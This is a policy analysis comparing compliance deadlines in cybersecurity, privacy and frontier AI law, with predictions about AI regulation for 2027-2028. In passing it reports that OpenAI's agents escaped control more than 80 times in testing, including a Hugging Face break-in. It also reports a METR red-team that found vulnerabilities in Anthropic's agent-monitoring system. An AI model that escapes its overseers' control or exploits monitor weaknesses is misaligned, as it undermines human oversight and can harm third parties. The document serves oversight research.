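Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded teams may achieve little if their findings do not affect development decisions. The published terms mostly cover what assessors may see and say. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of OpenAI's board, but none of the published terms appear to let an assessor delay a release. Adding assessors would not change that or give them access to developers that have not agreed to it.

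## What the cases share, where frontier AI differs, and the predictions that follow

The table compares eleven duties with specific dates, six from security and privacy and five from AI. The grace period runs from the rule's adoption or announcement to the day it first bound anyone.

| Duty | Grace period | Who checks | Who enforces | When firms acted | Gap between paper and practice | Did the date move? |
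|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards (Visa's 2007 deadlines) | 9 to 12 months | Assessor the firm pays, for the largest merchants | Visa, through merchants' banks | 40% of the largest had validated by July, 65% by October, 77% by year end | In most years over half of certified firms had lapsed by the interim check | No, but Visa softened the penalty |
| US hospitals (HIPAA Security Rule) | 2 years | The provider | HHS | Two jumps, after 2005 and 2009 (doubtful data) | 14% of audited organisations had an adequate risk analysis eleven years later | No, but its revision keeps slipping |
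| GDPR | 2 years | The firm | National regulators | Half of popular sites rewrote their privacy policy in the last month | 12% of consent pop-ups met three basic conditions in 2019 | No |
| New York financial firms (Part 500) | 6 months to 2 years | The firm, which signs a certificate | NYDFS | No count; EyeMed finished its login controls 2½ years late | False certificates, mostly found after breaches | No |
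| EU financial firms (DORA) | 2 years, but 7 weeks for a key standard | Supervisors' automated checks | National supervisors | 40% of Dutch registers accepted in 2025, 94% in 2026 | An accepted register can still omit suppliers | No |
| US defence contractors (CMMC Phase II) | 2 years | Assessor the firm pays | Pentagon | Average self-reported score of 51 out of 110 in May 2026 | Ten of ten contractors reviewed in 2022 broke the standard | Yes, suspended |
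| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 1 year, and 2 before fines | The developer | AI Office | 5 training-data summaries in January 2026, 39 when fines became possible | Most summaries got a C | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 2 years, now over 3 | Mostly the provider | National authorities | Not yet due | Not yet known | Yes, by 16 months |
| Seoul pledge | 9 months | Nobody | Nobody | Six of sixteen companies published in the last ten days | Most missed part of the pledge, according to a watchdog | No |
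| California SB 53 | 3 months | The developer | Attorney general | Leading developers already had frameworks | One disputed release, no ruling | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 12 months | The developer | Attorney general and NYDFS | Due 1 January 2027 | Not yet known | Yes, by nine months |

### Patterns across the cases, and the exceptions

Compliance counts jump around the deadline, but they record when firms finished, and many started much earlier. In July 2007, when only 40% of the largest merchants had validated, another 50% had submitted their paperwork and were fixing the problems it revealed, according to Visa figures in ATM Marketplace. The remaining 10% were on their first assessment. Every large merchant had therefore begun, and part of the autumn jump came from merchants finishing slow repairs. Experts quoted in Digital Transactions' *Key PCI Deadline Passes With Half of Big Merchants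 Compliant* thought that merchants cared more about getting the best transaction fees than about the fines.

Compliance bunches most tightly when firms need no outside help. Websites could rewrite a privacy policy in the last month and AI companies could publish a framework in the last ten days, while merchants who needed an assessor complied over many months. The timing model predicts this, since firms lose little by waiting when there is no queue.

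Firms also seem to time their compliance to the date they expect punishment to start. Websites hurried to comply by May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and could not have known that the first fines over cookies were two and a half years away. AI developers had seen that delay. Most of them missed the date when the training-data summary requirement began to apply, but published their summaries by the time the Commission could fine them.

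In nearly every case in the table, organisations changed their documents before their practices. At the organisations that HHS audited, 75% had posted their privacy notice on their website, but 6% managed their security risks adequately. One exception is encrypted web connections, which spread quickly around the GDPR deadline and kept spreading, probably because they cost websites little. Some paperwork, such as DORA's registers, is also useful in itself.

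A mandate's effects last longer where somebody checks compliance. French websites fixed their cookie banners after CNIL fined Google and Facebook, and mostly kept them fixed. Websites also cut their use of outside vendors in 2018, but no fines followed, and the cuts had disappeared by the end of that year. The payment card firms complicate this pattern, because an assessor visits them every year and they still lapse in between. A firm that knows when the assessor is coming can relax for the rest of the year.

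Dates that depend on scarce assessors or missing standards tend to slip, as CMMC's Phase II and the EU's high-risk duties did. But a late standard doesn't always delay the date. DORA and the EU's rules on AI models both started on time, and their key documents did arrive, though only weeks beforehand. Visa's dates also held despite depending on outside assessors, but they covered only about 1,200 merchants. New York moved its RAISE Act date for political reasons, not because of any shortage.

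Some legislators have anticipated this problem. The 2025 draft of SB 53 would not have required yearly audits until 2030, to give what a California Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry" time to grow.

The evidence is weakest for the idea that each postponement makes firms take the next deadline less seriously. CMMC is the only case with two retreats, and nobody has measured whether contractors will act later next time. SecureWorld's *The CMMC Phase II Suspension* gives a hint that they might, quoting an observer who said that firms that had prepared only for the certificate were asking their consultants about refunds. However, AI developers published training-data summaries in the same weeks that the EU postponed its high-risk rules, so delaying one duty did not stop firms from meeting another in the same law.

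Three of the eleven dates moved. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it suggests a starting estimate of about one in four for the chance that a date will move after a government has adopted it.

### Reasons to expect better from AI developers

The Pentagon dealt with tens of thousands of suppliers, while only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks. These developers are rich, so they can't object, as small machine shops did, that they can't afford to comply. They employ more experts on their own models than any regulator does. Outsiders read what they publish, and the Midas Project compared GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's framework within days of the model's release. Three of the developers also published frameworks before anybody asked for one, whereas most hospitals had not done risk analyses before they were asked to.

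However, despite their money and expertise, these companies were not prompt in publishing their training-data summaries. Such a summary can help competitors and copyright holders, while a framework reveals very little. Developers therefore look rather like the ad-funded websites that updated their policies on time but kept the trackers that earned them money.

Public attention also catches fewer incidents than it seems to. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and OpenAI then refused to describe all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says that it has published a technical report and an independent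 one, and that every major AI lab has found the same problem. No court has tested the allegations, but if 80 is even roughly right, outsiders had heard about only a small part of what happened.

In Smalley's account, the suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not invoke SB 53. The False Claims Act was used similarly against defence contractors that reported false scores. Older laws can fill gaps in a new mandate, but only after the harm. The suit asks for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 events once, which it may not, the total would be $200,000, a fifth of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. California also asks the court to stop the alleged practices, which could lead to an order to change how OpenAI tests its models. Such an order would probably matter more than the money.

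### Reasons to expect worse

In cybersecurity, an outside body usually writes the list of controls, as with the 110 requirements for defence contractors, but AI has no settled list. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' frameworks differ in how they define risk levels, how often they test, and what they promise to do about a dangerous result. For example, some mention deleting the model, while others mention only pausing its development.

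So each developer writes its own standard and can also rewrite it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks and compared the material changes with the developers' own accounts of the revisions. Eight of the revisions came with such an account. For 64% of the changes in those eight, the account did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if naming the general topic is counted as enough. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the example "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

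Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, but developers added 173 new commitments in the same revisions. Including those, they added or strengthened about 250 commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230. One revision by Meta accounted for 57 of the additions, and the counts give trivial and vital commitments equal weight. More worryingly, the developers' accounts of the changes left out 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

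Zhu's strict measure was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53's duty to justify changes took effect and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but there is no sign of improvement. The study's main weakness is that language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu, who designed the coding rules, settled the disputes. The models agreed well on which changes were material and less well on whether a developer had properly announced them.

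Zhu points out that this is a problem for auditors, because checking a company against the current text means accepting every quiet weakening as the new baseline. A payment card merchant, by contrast, cannot delete the rule on security patches before an assessment.

AI assessors also depend on developers for access, and what they find depends on how much access they get. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they gave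 much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Defence contractors, by contrast, could not choose which of the 110 requirements an assessor was allowed to examine.

### How many models fit into one delay

A hospital's records system might stay in place for a decade, so a two-year grace period covers a small part of its life. AI models change much faster. A fair way to see what the EU's 16-month delay means is to look back over a similar period. Between August 2025 and September 2026:

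- OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol
- Anthropic brought out Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5
- Google released Gemini 3
- Mistral released its third generation of models, counted here as one

That is ten releases in about fourteen months, or eleven or twelve in sixteen, and the true number is higher because the list is incomplete. AI Accountability Lab's count also suggests frequent releases, though it includes less capable models. In August 2026, the lab listed 20 models released in the previous twelve months that should have had a training-data summary and didn't.

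The delay applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not to the models themselves. But a company that sells hiring software built on one of these models could replace the model three or four times before December 2027, and any tests it runs now would then cover a product that no longer exists when the duty starts. In that respect, waiting is more reasonable than it was for a hospital. Still, testing skills and procedures carry over from one model to the next, just as a defence contractor's login controls kept their value after the Pentagon suspended the certificates.

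Frameworks change quickly too. Zhu reports that Anthropic's compliance framework, a separate document written with laws such as SB 53 in mind, went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so readers cannot check the company's list of changes against the earlier versions.

### Eight predictions for 2027 and 2028

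The probabilities below are judgements, and each applies only if its condition holds.

| If | Then | Probability | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The RAISE Act applies on 1 January 2027 | At least three-quarters of the large developers that register will have a public framework by the end of that month | 90% | A comparison of registered firms with their websites finds fewer |
| The EU keeps 2 August 2027 as the date for older general-purpose models | More than half of the training-data summaries for those models that appear in 2027 will appear in July or August | 75% | Dated lists show most of them earlier or later in the year |
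| No law requires developers to list each change to a framework | Developers' accounts will miss more than half of the material changes made in 2027 and 2028 | 70% | A repeat of Zhu's strict measure finds 50% or less |
| California's first incident report gives a count and the definition stays as it is | It will list fewer than ten critical safety incidents for 2026 | 75% | The report lists ten or more |
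| California or New York announces a penalty under its frontier AI law by the end of 2028 | The case will have started with a known incident, a complaint or a whistleblower | 85% | The state says that a routine review of documents started it |
| No law requires developers to admit embedded assessors | At most four developers will have them at the end of 2027 | 75% | Five or more have published agreements |
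| Illinois's audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 | At most one developer's first audit will find that it did not substantially comply | 80% | Two or more published summaries say so |
| The main standards for high-risk AI are still missing at the end of March 2027 | The EU will postpone at least some of the December 2027 duties again | 35% | The duties apply in full on 2 December 2027 |

Most developers should be able to meet New York's deadline with the frameworks they wrote for California. The most likely exceptions are developers that have never published a framework and companies that only recently passed $500 million in revenue.

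The prediction on older models tests whether developers aim for the day fines become possible, as they seem to have done in 2026. The Commission already has its powers this time, so that day is also the compliance deadline. Other developers could spoil the test by publishing summaries early, as Microsoft did for very old models. Developers might also withdraw old models from the EU, which would leave few summaries to count.

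Seven of the eight revisions with an account that Zhu studied had strict rates above 55%, which is why the third prediction's probability isn't closer to 50%. The prediction would fail most easily if developers published redlines, copies of the document with every edit marked, because no change would then go undisclosed. Anthropic has published them for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

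The predicted number of incident reports is low because SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Pho reported that, according to the state, even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. DORA, which defines incidents much more broadly, drew thousands of reports in its first year. California's number could still be higher than expected, because nervous companies sometimes over-report, as they did under the SEC's rule. If New York's office uses its rule-making power to cover break-ins by a company's own models, its first count should be much larger than California's.

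Penalties will probably be rare. There is perhaps a 35% chance that either state announces one under these laws by the end of 2028, given how long the first GDPR fines over cookies took. Any penalty will most likely follow an incident, as did most of New York's false-certificate cases and the EU's first inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. But a routine examination caught Residential Mortgage Services, so the chance that something else prompts one is not negligible.

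Only Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to embedded assessors, though Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. The Seoul pledge suggests that such support is weak evidence of later compliance. Six of the sixteen companies did not publish even a framework by the date they had promised, and accepting embedded assessors is a much bigger step.

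### Illinois and the December 2027 date

Illinois will be the best test of outside assessment because it is the first state to require it. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must report material deviations and conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation.

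These rules are better than the ones in force for Gujarat's polluting plants before the trial, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants did when so many falsely passed. An AI audit also depends much more on judgement than a pollution reading does, and "substantial" compliance allows many small failures. The auditor will be checking the company against promises the company wrote itself. The first round of reports will therefore probably be clean, which would be weak evidence that a company had complied, while even one failed audit would be quite strong evidence that the auditors were doing their job.

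Illinois lawmakers have already moved the start from 2027 to 2028, and there is perhaps a 35% chance that they or Congress will postpone, narrow or cancel the duty before it begins. A shortage of auditors would be a poor excuse. If each audit took 104 staff-weeks, as much as Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI, then twelve developers would need

$$\frac{12 \times 104}{46} \approx 27$$

full-time assessors. That is a lot for the small evaluation groups, but the law leaves a year to hire and train them, and large accounting firms can do some of the work.

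Congress is the greater danger to the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would override them (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Senate draft would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, so an override need not mean weaker rules. Neither draft appears to have become law. There is perhaps a 30% chance that Congress cancels the main duties in California or New York by the end of 2028.

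The EU's date of 2 December 2027 depends on standards, and the timing of any new delay is fairly predictable. The last postponement took about eight months from proposal to law. At the same speed, the Commission would have to propose another by early April 2027. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the main standards are still missing at that point, since only one had appeared by October 2026. With a 35% chance of postponement in that case and 5% otherwise, the overall chance is

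$$0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.29$$

That is close to the one in four suggested by the older cases. Factors such as the EU's record with the first date and the pressure to cut the cost of regulation push it higher. But a second delay would embarrass the people who chose the first delay partly to make the date certain, and the amending law removed any need to wait for the standards. If no one has proposed another delay by the summer of 2027, the date will probably hold, and providers who have done nothing will have about five months left.

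If the date holds, the exemption for systems already on the market will give companies a reason to launch hiring and credit software in the autumn of 2027, much as truck buyers bought early before the 2007 pollution standards. Nobody keeps a good count of such software, so this prediction would be hard to check.

### Design choices the evidence favours

Duties that need no assessor can start early. Nearly all of the largest merchants told Visa that they had stopped keeping prohibited card data before most of them had passed the full assessment. These were self-reports, but the order made sense because a simple step against the worst risk didn't have to wait for the rest. For AI, the obvious candidate is Zhu's proposal that developers list every material change to a framework and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The EU's AI Office already receives each update within five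 business days under the Code of Practice, so it could check these lists without hiring anyone.

The objection is that early duties of this kind mostly produce documents, which is what firms are best at producing. Zhu also warns that a company could mark every edit and leave readers to find the important ones. Having to announce each weakened promise also gives developers another reason to write vague ones. These are good reasons not to count a change list as a safety measure, but it costs little to produce and outsiders can check it against the text.

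Spot checks suit AI developers much better than they suited defence contractors. If a regulator visited a different one of twelve developers each quarter, chosen at random, each developer would face a one-in-three chance of a visit each year. A defence contractor's chance would have been about 3%, even if the Pentagon had used all its certified assessors. The Gujarat trial re-checked 20% of readings. Charnock and colleagues include unannounced assessments among their options, but prefer assessors who stay on site continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

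Critics would object, with some justification, that nobody can judge the safety of a frontier model in a surprise visit and that unannounced outsiders are a security risk. A spot check would have to stick to narrow facts, such as whether the monitoring system covers everywhere the company says it does, or whether the internal incident log matches what the company reported. Inspectors would also need a legal right of entry. California's attorney general had to rely on subpoenas, and the complaint says OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information".

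Central payment of assessors is supported by the best experiment but is used the least. New York already charges developers for the running costs of its new AI office, so adding assessors' fees to that bill would be a small step. The office could then assign the assessors itself. For defence contractors, CSIS suggests loans or grants towards certification costs, and Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer some help. Such subsidies help small firms but don't reduce the conflict of interest, because the contractor still chooses its assessor.

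The Gujarat trial tested its changes as a package, so we can't tell from it how much central payment achieves alone. A public pool might pay too little to attract people whom AI companies want to hire, or a government might use it to send friendly assessors to favoured companies. Developers could fairly complain if the office assigned them an assessor with weak security. Letting a developer reject one assessor from a short list, with reasons, would address some of these concerns without restoring its free choice of assessor.

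For both CMMC and the EU's high-risk duties, fixed dates with narrow exceptions would have worked better than postponing the requirements for everyone. Fixed dates also protect the firms that prepared, because postponement teaches them that they should have waited.

But firms and officials can overuse exceptions. GAO worried about this with the Pentagon's waivers, and the EU Code's exception for companies that find no qualified evaluator carries the same risk. Keeping a deadline when the standard is late can also make careful firms do the work twice, as some did under DORA. Lawmakers could avoid that by starting the compliance period on the day the standard is published, but then companies would gain from every month of delay, and their experts sit on the committees that write the standards. A better rule would also set a final deadline that applies whether or not the standard exists, with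 interim guidance published well before it.
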